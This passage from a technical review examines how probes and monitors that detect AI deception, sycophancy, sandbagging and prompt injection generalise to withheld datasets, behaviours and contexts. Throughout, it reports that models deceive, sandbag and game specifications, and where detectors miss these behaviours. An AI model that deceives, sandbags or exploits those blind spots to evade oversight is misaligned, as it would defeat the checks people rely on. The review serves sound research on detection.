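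Single-class datasets cannot explain the whole gap, either. Fomin recalculated it on mixed datasets only, leaving out one that is 95% malicious, and it was still 12.5 points. One of the remaining five is split almost evenly between malicious and benign prompts, so recognising the source would not help the probe there. Accuracy on that dataset was 94.5% with the official test set and 69.1% when the dataset was withheld from training. The lost accuracy must have come from a difference between that dataset's malicious and benign prompts, such as a habit of wording, that does not occur in the other datasets.

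#### Looking for the shortcuts

To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after a dataset was removed. The retention of feature j is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the probe trained on all datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight in the probe trained without dataset i. As an invented example, suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 2.2 and 0.1 when each of three datasets is removed in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 1.1 and 0.05, so the retention is 0.05. The feature owes nearly all its weight to the third dataset.

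Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. Eight of the 14 hardly distinguished malicious from benign prompts. The other six were clearly more active on malicious prompts, so a simpler check would have passed them. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

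The count depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% of the features at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but someone still has to look at the feature to decide whether it is spurious. For example, if only one dataset contains instructions hidden in tool output, a feature that detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed, even though such instructions are a real sign of an attack.

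#### Remedies that failed

If shortcuts cause the gap, suppressing them should narrow it. Fomin tried seven remedies, which changed the overall result on withheld datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The gap on Llama was 8.4 points.

- Adversarial training, which penalises a probe when a second classifier can tell the datasets apart, added 0.4 points, with unstable results on individual datasets.
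- Three schemes that gave records different weights, to balance the datasets or the categories of attack, cost between 0.5 and 1.0 points.
- Balancing malicious and benign prompts made almost no difference.
- Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma added 0.7 points.
- Removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset cost 1.75 points.

Fomin found that removing 16 random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, less than removing the 16 directions that identify datasets, so the dataset directions must also carry information about attacks. The effect of removing the dataset directions varied from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another. Those directions also held 9.2% of the probe's weight, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. The two kinds of information seem to overlap, which would explain why methods that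 try to remove one and keep the other have so little effect.

The experiment shows that the gap exists and that the probe relies on features tied to particular datasets. This reliance plausibly explains the gap, but there is no direct proof, and Fomin does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause it. Deleting all 14 of them on Llama changed the score by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information.

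Withholding a single dataset also leaves similar datasets in the training data. When Fomin withheld whole categories of attack, AUROC fell by another 2.8 points. The largest change was on two similar datasets of plainly harmful requests, where accuracy was 71.1% when each was withheld separately and 44.6% when both were withheld. On one dataset of email attacks, however, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the related datasets were also withheld, so training on related data can evidently lower a probe's accuracy as well as raise it.

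### Essays from nine collections

The same problem appears in a task unrelated to safety. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* uses 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. The probes use the activations of seven embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, to estimate the writer's level on the standard European scale. The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the official level and penalises large misses more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

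Averaged over all models, layers and probe types, kappa was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same mixture of collections as the training essays. When a whole collection was withheld, kappa was 0.379, about 35% lower. It dropped for every model size, layer and probe type.

The mix of levels differs between collections, which gives a probe shortcuts. Of the 806 Italian essays, all but 31 are at the second and third levels from the bottom, while one English collection has only one essay at the two lowest levels combined. A probe that detects Italian can therefore rule out most levels without using any information about the quality of the writing. Topic is another shortcut, because examiners set different topics at different levels.

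The researchers also trained a baseline on only three numbers: essay length, average sentence length and average word length. Its kappa fell too, from 0.446 to 0.336. The baseline did not use vocabulary or topic, so part of the drop must occur because length relates to level differently in different collections, as it would if one exam asked for longer essays than another. The probes' lead over the baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what they added to the length measures in the random split did not transfer.

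Some of the drop may come from differences in what the labels mean across collections, rather than from shortcuts. In two of the collections, a level is the average of three raters' judgements. In another, 37 judges compared essays in pairs and the researchers converted the resulting ranking into levels. In one Portuguese collection, the label is the level of the student's course. Even a perfect judge of writing would disagree with some of these labels. Kappa also tends to be lower when nearly all the test essays are at one or two levels, as in the Italian collection, even if the typical error is no larger.

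The size of the drop depends on how different the groups are. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* cites research on essays by American students in which probes still reached a kappa of about 0.67 on essay questions absent from training. The students, language and grading method were much the same as in training.

### Recognising the task

Even within one dataset, records form many small groups if a model attempts each task several times. A random split then puts some attempts at a task in the training set and others in the test set, so the predictor can learn which tasks the model usually fails.

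Zhao (2026) encountered this in *GRADE* while testing a new way to predict failures of AI agents. The method represents each run as a graph of which earlier steps each step relied on. For example, the step that confirms a booking relies on the step that read the price. Four numbers summarise the graph, including the number of links per step and the length of the longest chain. Zhao measured how much these numbers raised AUROC over a baseline that uses only the size of the run, counted in steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Three of six collections of runs showed a gain under random folds, but those three had very different results when all the runs of a task were kept in the same fold.

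On runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, the gain fell from 0.085 under random folds to −0.011 when whole tasks were withheld. The collection has 600 runs but only 35 tasks, about 17 runs for each, and every successful run comes from one of five tasks. Under random folds, a predictor can do well by matching a run to similar training runs from those five tasks, which it can't do when whole tasks are withheld. The new estimate is itself very imprecise because so few tasks have any successful runs. Zhao concludes that the gain is no longer established, not that the graph is useless.

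On tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the gain fell from 0.046 to 0.028, so about 60% of it remained. The data cover 165 tasks, each run once by each of four models, so recognising a task helps less. The remaining gain was consistent across random divisions of the data. However, when Zhao resampled the tasks to see how much the result depended on which tasks were chosen, the interval included zero.

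The largest gain, 0.142, was on SWE-Gym, another collection of coding runs. It has one run per task, so every split already withholds whole tasks, and the check cannot measure the effect of repeated tasks. When Zhao gave the baseline two extra inputs, the logarithm and the reciprocal of the number of steps, the gain fell to −0.006. The graph features had apparently been helping a linear model capture a curved relation between a run's length and its chance of failure, which no way of splitting by task would have revealed.

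Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used a within-task AUROC, which removes task difficulty entirely but requires more than one attempt per task. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that with a single attempt per task, the only option is to build a predictor that uses just the question and measure how much the full predictor improves on it. Without that baseline, a high AUROC could come from task difficulty alone. Even a model's own certainty largely reflects the question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one measure of certainty ranked right answers above wrong ones 80% of the time across questions but 58% of the time within a question.

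### Telling lost shortcuts from real differences

A low score on a withheld group does not prove that the predictor relied on a shortcut. The group may be hard to predict from any data, or its labels may follow a rule that cannot be learned from the other groups. To help separate these cases, researchers split the withheld group's records into training and test sets, keeping near copies in the same set, and train a new predictor on the training set. They then compare its test score with that of the predictor trained on the other groups.

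If both predictors do badly, the labels are probably noisy or the group is inherently hard to predict, although a small group may also have too few records to learn from. If only the predictor trained on the other groups does badly, the withheld group contains a usable pattern that the others lack.

Ye and colleagues compared predictors trained on one group of BIG-bench records with predictors trained on all of them. Gopher, a family with few records, was reasonably predictable from its own records, with an R-squared of 0.74, but training on every family raised this to 0.87. Results with no examples in the prompt were harder to predict than results with two or three when the predictor trained on everything, but about equally hard when it trained on each kind alone. The other records helped less with the no-example results because scores change sharply between no examples and one, and more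 smoothly after that. Larger models were harder to predict even when each predictor trained on 1,000 records from its own size class, so their difficulty does seem to be intrinsic.

Fomin's results allow a similar comparison for the six datasets with official test sets. The "same source" column gives accuracy on a dataset when the training data include it along with the others, so it only approximates the accuracy from training on that dataset alone. The two accuracies are also measured on different samples of prompts.

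| Dataset | Malicious | Same source | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |

Deepset and qualifire have almost the same accuracy when withheld, but for different reasons that the last column alone does not show. Deepset is hard even for a probe that has trained on it (its test set has only 116 prompts, so the difference of 2.5 points could be chance). Qualifire is easy for a probe that has trained on it, so a probe trained without it lacks something it could learn only from qualifire.

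When a predictor scores high on a source it was trained on and low when that source is withheld, it may have exploited the source's quirks, or the source may define its labels differently. In the even split of the jayavibhav dataset, the lost pattern might be an accident of wording or reflect a different idea of what counts as malicious. Applying the predictor trained on that dataset to the others would show whether its pattern works anywhere else. If it does not, asking people to relabel a sample from several datasets under one definition would show whether inconsistent labels are the cause. For the learner essays, where the definitions are known to differ, relabelling is the obvious first step.

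Accuracy can also fall because the predictor's scores shift up or down for a whole group while their order stays the same. Fomin's probe normally raised an alarm at 0.5, but the best cut-off for withheld datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. A few labelled prompts from a new dataset might be enough to correct such a shift. AUROC within the dataset does not depend on the cut-off, so it can be used to judge how much of the problem would remain after the cut-off was corrected. It ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 among the mixed datasets, so a better cut-off would fix little of the problem on some of them.

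When a dataset of instructions hidden in tool output was withheld from training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in it and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both models saw the same prompts, so the prompts' difficulty alone can't explain the failure on Qwen. Either the Qwen probe had learned a pattern from the other datasets that didn't apply to this one, or its scores had shifted below the cut-off.

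The amount of training data also needs checking, because withholding a large group removes many records. Zhao trained the failure predictor on five collections of agent runs and tested it on SWE-Gym, where its AUROC was 0.590. The AUROC fell to 0.343, well below chance, when Zhao removed the other two coding collections from training. The drop suggests that the predictor needs related tasks, but the training set had also shrunk from 2,738 runs to 1,538, and Zhao notes that the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Removing 1,200 runs at random from all five collections, so that some coding runs remained, would show how much of the drop comes from the smaller training set.

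## What happens when a behaviour is held out

To test a predictor on a new behaviour, researchers must first decide what counts as a different behaviour. Suppose a probe is trained on models that lie about facts, then tested on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Sandbagging involves deliberately giving wrong answers, so it could be a new behaviour or just lying in a new context. A model role-playing a dishonest salesman also says false things, but only because someone asked it to. One researcher could count lying about facts, sandbagging and this kind of role-play as a single behaviour, while another could count them as three.

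### Counting behaviours

Papers divide the same conduct in very different ways. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) separates lies into fabrication, omission and exaggeration. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use sixteen kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that three correlated factors described people's ratings of chatbot conversations significantly better than one, but also found evidence of a single overall construct. Those ratings could justify counting sycophancy as three behaviours or as one.

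The count of behaviours matters because it determines which relatives of the withheld behaviour stay in the training data. In the earlier example with six behaviours, the variance between behaviours was 400, and interaction and noise added 75. Suppose the behaviours come in families, with 300 of the 400 between families and 100 within them. With plenty of data, a predictor trained on the rest of the family has an expected squared error of 100 + 75, or 13.2 points as a root mean square. If the whole family is absent, the error is 21.8 points, as before. Both figures are leave-one-behaviour-out scores, so a team could reduce its error from 21.8 to 13.2 points by relabelling lying as five narrower behaviours, without improving the predictor.

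Careful test design removes some of the overlap. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, built tests for 24 traits and scored every reference answer against the other traits' criteria as well. They then replaced any question that also brought out a trait it was not meant to measure. This screening can't separate traits that are related by nature, such as power-seeking and self-preservation.

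### Withholding functions, classes and test types

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, dealt with the counting problem by withholding groups at several levels. Their method, BELUGA, uses a behavioural test suite, a collection of small tests, each checking one thing a language system should do. Each function, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", belongs to a class, such as negation. The tests also come in three types. Some compare the answer with a correct label, some check that it stays the same after a harmless change (such as replacing "Mary" with "Maria"), and some check that it moves in an expected direction.

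"Behaviour" here means a language skill, and the same model is both trained and tested on these skills, so there is no separate predictor. The design is otherwise the same, with BERT, an older language model, tested on one withheld function, class or test type at a time. The scores below are percentages averaged over several training methods. Each is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on withheld tests and the score on the task's ordinary test set.

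| Task | Function withheld | Class withheld | Test type withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 86.0 | 78.2 | 69.5 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 75.0 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 49.2 | 46.7 | 43.5 |

The scores fall as the withheld group gets broader. Some of this may be due to lost training data, since withholding the labelled type removes about 68,000 of the 85,000 sentiment tests. But results on individual functions also depend on whether closely related functions stay in the training data. Most training methods improved reading comprehension for possessive pronouns when tests on personal pronouns were kept, but far fewer did when the whole class was withheld.

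Training on a closely related behaviour can also make the held-out one harder to predict. In the paraphrase suite, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same, while "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. The two functions have almost identical wording but opposite labels. A model trained on one can learn to apply its label to every question pair with that structure, and so get the other function entirely wrong. Withholding both functions gave better results. Sycophancy data contain a similar pair, because agreement with a true claim and agreement with a false one can be worded the same way.

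One sentiment model also failed when the labelled tests were withheld, calling 95% of film reviews negative when only 47% were. A model that gives every review the same answer passes any test that only checks whether its answer stays the same.

### Training on one behaviour or on all but one

Many studies of probes report a transfer matrix instead of a leave-one-behaviour-out score. Each row is a behaviour used for training, and each column is a behaviour used for testing. For example, a probe trained only on lying has separate scores for sandbagging and flattery. The diagonal shows how well each probe does on the behaviour it was trained on. With eight behaviours, the matrix has 56 off-diagonal scores, while leave-one-behaviour-out has eight scores, each from a probe trained on the other seven behaviours.

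An invented example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose activations contain one feature common to all behaviours and one local feature for each behaviour, all with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Positive and negative examples differ by 1 on the common feature and by 3 on their own behaviour's local feature. The probe's direction is the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. After training on equal amounts of data from k behaviours, its weight is 1 on the common feature and 3/k on each of the k local ones. On a withheld behaviour, only the common feature helps and the local ones add noise, so

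$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/k}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the gap between the two classes in standard deviations. With one training behaviour, the AUROC is 0.99 on that behaviour and 0.59 on any other. With seven it is 0.68 on the withheld one, because the local features are diluted. A probe that used only the common feature would reach 0.76. A transfer matrix would therefore understate what training on a variety of behaviours can achieve.

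The leave-one-behaviour-out score also doesn't show which training behaviours influenced it. A high score may come from a single closely related behaviour in the training data, which a matrix of pairwise transfer scores would show as one high cell in an otherwise low column. A low score may come from a related behaviour with opposite labels, as in the paraphrase suite.

A matrix can also show that transfer works better in one direction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied Llama-3.1-70B and compared instructed deception, which the system prompt orders, with spontaneous deception, which the scenario only rewards. These are arguably two contexts for one behaviour. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the highest AUROC in the other direction was 0.918. The difference was far greater when the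 task was to classify the kind of deception. After training on instructed examples, the classifier recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 100% and 92% in the reverse direction. With only two groups, leave-one-out trains on the same data as the matrix, but averaging its two folds would have hidden the asymmetry.

Some tests withhold less than their name implies. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue AI agents, reports a leave-one-category-out test in which a language model judge lost only 0.02 on average. The test withheld a category by deleting its examples from the judge's prompt, but the judge's training data may well have included descriptions of such attacks. The same test includes a detector made of fixed rules, which has no training data to withhold.

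*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model as a monitor on some types of misbehaviour and tested it on types withheld from training. The monitor improved on the types it had trained on but generalised poorly to specification gaming, where a model meets the literal terms of a task but defeats its purpose.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their sixteen kinds of deception. They inserted plain factual statements as Gemma 2 9B's answers, under a system prompt that asked for either honesty or one kind of deception. They trained the probe to classify which prompt the model had received from its activations. They excluded the last five tokens of the answer so that the probe could not rely on whether the finished statement was true.

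They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive responses, including sandbagging, role-play and lies under pressure.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to be deceptive | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on small samples from three of them | 0.721 |
| Best of the sixteen, chosen separately for each dataset | 0.797 |

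The last score is optimistic because the researchers picked each winning probe using the same responses they scored it on. The choice was still partly stable. When they split a dataset in half, the same probe won on both halves 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the behaviour being predicted, so that behaviour is no longer held out.

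The largest gain came on a dataset in which a model has a reason to lie about well-known facts. The generic probe had an AUROC of 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. In one case, the generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson.

The study also includes a transfer matrix, which shows how probes performed on sixteen artificial datasets, each targeting one kind of deception. The probe trained on the matching kind ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the generic probe on 12. Many of the other probes also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as evidence of a common signal of deceptive intent.

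Each probe in this matrix was trained on prompts of a single kind, so the other fifteen kinds were absent from its training. The study includes no score for a probe trained on fifteen kinds and tested on the sixteenth. The artificial datasets also told the model how to deceive, though in different words from the training prompts. These instructions probably make transfer easier than it would be for deception that nobody requested.

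Behaviours can also be counted by grouping those whose probes give similar outputs. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so holding out forgery while keeping the other five would be an easy test. The counterfeit probe belonged to no group, although its prompt ("make up fake sources or evidence") resembled the forgery prompt ("fabricate details or evidence"). The wording of a definition is evidently a poor guide to which behaviours' probes will correlate.

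### Agreement, praise and separate probes

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for separate mechanisms in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They studied agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise of the user. Their main datasets contain arithmetic and simple facts that the model has been shown to know, and vary the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. For each behaviour, they computed a direction in activation space by subtracting the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it.

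In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions for agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout.

The researchers also added each direction to the model's activations while it generated text. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average over layers, and changed the most affected other behaviour by 1.0 point. The effect was less specific in Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

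None of these behaviours was held out, since each had its own labelled direction. The geometry does suggest how a transfer test would go. If $w_a$ is the direction for agreement and $w_p$ the one for praise, the average agreement score of responses with praise exceeds that of responses without it by

$$w_a \cdot w_p = \lVert w_a \rVert \, \lVert w_p \rVert \cos\theta$$

At a cosine of zero, the agreement detector gives both sets of responses the same average score, and its AUROC for praise would probably be close to 0.5. A cosine of 0.2 could still produce some separation if praise changes the activations a lot. Flattery and false agreement may also occur together in real conversations, so the rate of one could help predict the rate of the other even if separate mechanisms produce them.

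This result also complicates earlier work on a single "sycophancy" direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction computed from mixed labels overlaps with the directions of all the behaviours in the mixture. Detecting praise with a probe trained on such a mixture would therefore not test the probe on a new behaviour.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each probe on new datasets for the same behaviour, so the scores measure transfer between contexts rather than transfer to a held-out behaviour.

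The study shows that the best settings differ between behaviours. The best layer for detection was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. Logistic regression averaged over all tokens did best on the new data for deception (AUROC 0.722) and high stakes (0.774). On sycophancy, a probe that read only the last token did best (0.879, compared with 0.825 for the averaged logistic regression). Choosing the type of probe without sycophancy data would therefore have lowered AUROC on sycophancy by about 0.05, even if the probe was then trained on sycophancy. The loss may reflect the dataset more than the behaviour, because the sycophantic and candid replies follow a template and differ mainly in their final words.

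### Do misaligned behaviours move together?

The case for a shared mechanism rests mostly on correlations between behaviours. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found an average correlation of 0.54 between them. A single principal component, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much variation as possible, explained 60.2% of the variance. It had a correlation of 0.963 with strategic deception and 0.232 with sandbagging. Squaring these correlations shows that it explained about 93% of the variance in strategic deception and 5% in sandbagging. By this measure, sandbagging is quite separate from other strategic deception, and a model's general tendency to misbehave would do little to predict it.

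Differences between finished models could have many causes, including size and developer. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, changed the models themselves. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours in eight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, for 104 combinations in total. The shift in a behaviour is

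$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

where r is its rate before fine-tuning and r′ its rate afterwards. A rise from 0.20 to 0.60 gives a shift of 0.5, because the rate has covered half the distance to 1.

When measuring spread, EMERGE drops test questions on subjects that the fine-tuning data covered. For the two datasets that directly teach hallucination or sycophancy, it also leaves the taught behaviour out of the overall average.

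The shifts were strongly related. After the researchers removed differences between datasets, one component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction. They summarised this as an effective number of dimensions,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component i. It would be 1 if all behaviours moved in step and 8 if they were unrelated with equal variances. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels.

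That looks promising for leave-one-behaviour-out. Domingues and colleagues published averages for each model that are enough for a small test with the additive predictor from the worked table, though they did not fit a predictor themselves. The forecast for a held-out behaviour is the model's average shift in the other seven. The table gives the results across the eight models.

| Withheld behaviour | Average shift | Mean absolute error |
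|---|---|---|
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Dangerous content | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Hallucination | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Sycophancy | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Deception | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The forecasts are good for three behaviours and very poor for weapons and deception. For weapons, they are much too high but rank the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For deception, they are too low for every model, and the rank correlation is only 0.48. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed on the other seven behaviours, so its forecast for deception was 0.02, while the actual shift was 0.43. Part of this gap is due to the formula, because the model already deceived in 70% of cases and a rise of 12 percentage points covered much of the remaining distance to 100%. Even so, deception was not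 predictable from the other behaviours, despite a strong common component.

One label can also cover tests with different results. Within sycophancy, the average shift was 0.25 on political opinions and close to zero on questions where the user asks "are you sure?". Holding out sycophancy in EMERGE therefore means predicting a mixture of these results, which would change with a different choice of questions.

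Which behaviours change together also depends on how the model was changed. Hunter and colleagues strengthened one trait at a time in three models and measured the effect on the others. These side effects were typically about a quarter the size of the intended effect, and three clusters of traits accounted for about half the variance. The correlation between trait A's effect on trait B and B's effect on A was only 0.18 with fine-tuning on demonstrations, compared with 0.56 with reinforcement learning. The two training methods' patterns of side effects had a correlation of only 0.42.

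Some of the links were surprising. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the trait definitions but no results, and its forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the effects of fine-tuning. Results from the same experiment on other models, where they exist, predict these effects much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

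### When a shared signal exists and the probe misses it

If two behaviours have a common cause inside the model, a predictor trained on one could work on the other. Whether it does depends on what it learned. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) separates these questions by reducing the activations to 100 dimensions and comparing a probe trained on other deception data with one trained on the target data.

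| Target | AUROC, trained on other data | AUROC, trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, reporting | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The 100 dimensions contain enough information to detect sandbagging, but the transferred probe uses a direction that mostly misses that information. This is similar to the invented example, in which the probe gave most of its weight to a local feature. A probe trained on sandbagging can use features that occur only there, so the high scores in the last column do not prove that the targets share a signal with the training data. Researchers would need to find one direction that works on both the training data and the targets to show a shared signal.

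Successful transfer does not prove a common mechanism either. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect AUROCs for probes trained on lies about one subject and tested on another, but warns that the probes may have learned the surface structure of the examples.

Training on more behaviours makes a probe rely less on an incidental feature only if some of those behaviours lack the feature. Suppose a probe is trained on fifteen kinds of deception and tested on a sixteenth, and every deceptive example of all sixteen has a system prompt that orders the model to deceive. The probe can then rely on traces of that order as heavily as if it had trained on one kind. Leave-one-behaviour-out would not reveal the problem, because the held-out examples contain the same sort of order. The probe could still fail on a model that deceives without being told to.

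## What happens when a context is held out

Like leave-one-behaviour-out, leave-one-context-out cannot reveal that a predictor relies on something that never varies in the data. The classic example is an early study of truth probes, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell collected true and false statements on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, with one topic left out of training, and tested it on that topic. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

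Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained the same kind of probes and tested them on negated statements such as "Paris is not in Germany". The probes could not reliably separate true statements from false ones, although the topics were familiar and little had changed except the word "not". Hardly any of the original statements contained a negation, so in every topic fold the probes had been trained and tested almost entirely on affirmative statements.

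### Why no topic fold could find the fault

An invented example shows how both results can be right. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations contain two features:

$$x_1 = 0.6\,t + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = 0.8\,t\,p + \text{noise}$$

The noise is independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The first feature tracks whether the statement is true. The second might track whether the things named in the statement belong together, as Paris and France do. If they do, that is good evidence that an affirmative statement is true, but evidence that a negated one is false.

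If all the training statements are affirmative, the best linear probe assigns the two features weights of 0.6 and 0.8. True affirmative statements then have an average score of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and accuracy on affirmative statements is 84% on every topic, whether or not it appeared in training. True negated statements have an average score of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, and accuracy on negated statements is 39%, which is worse than guessing. Training on affirmative statements from more topics would not change either accuracy.

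Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements reduces the second weight to zero. Accuracy is then 73% on both kinds. A test that withheld only topics, and used only affirmative statements, would therefore give the worse probe the higher score, 84% to 73%. Real activations seem to have a similar structure. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found one direction that separates true from false statements of both kinds, and another that also separates them, but with its sign reversed for negated statements.

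### Characters who believe false things

Adding negated statements to the training data fixes one fault, but other features of the data may still not vary. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. The fifteen characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which the character's beliefs conflict with the facts, producing 8,916 responses across three language models.

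The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the character it is playing would believe the answer. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user gets the same false information whether or not the character believes it. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail under this definition, though it might be useful for other purposes.

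In the first test, the true answers came after the ordinary assistant's system prompt and the false ones after the character's, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. In the second test, the researchers removed that clue by putting both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. A third test checked whether probes confuse truth with obedience. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one was in square brackets.

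The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated, outside any chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as replies in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
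| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on the same facts, including negated ones. Moving those facts into a chat and reading the activations at the token that ends the reply raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.899. Format was evidently a separate context, and splitting the folds only by topic would not have revealed its effect.

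The third and fourth probes scored well when the true and false answers had different prompts, but not when both answers shared one. Their training data used a system prompt or instruction to be honest or dishonest, so the prompt predicted the label there too. Under the character's prompt, the true answer is also the disobedient one and the less likely one. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that several probes were tracking obedience or likelihood. The last column supports the obedience explanation, because all five earlier probes in the table score below 0.2.

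For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions on which the system prompt calls for the wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers by their truth. The perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. The probe also scored at least 0.900 on the characters for all three language models, which is better evidence because the training data contained none of them. However, the researchers designed the probe after finding out why others failed.

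Other unvaried features probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on similar tests for likelihood and for a character's private beliefs, but its AUROC was still only 0.171 with a shared prompt.

### Choosing what to carry over

If a probe fails in a new context because it relies on the wrong features, a better choice of features might help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests this by training probes on one dataset of role-played deception and evaluating them on three others. It therefore measures transfer in one direction only and does not hold out each dataset in turn. One of the test datasets, on sandbagging, may count as a new behaviour as well as a new context.

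To find an upper limit, the researchers first reduced the activations to 100 principal components and added components to the probe one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. They still fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. On average, between 8 and 15 components were enough. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The new dataset guided the choice of components, so these are not held-out scores.

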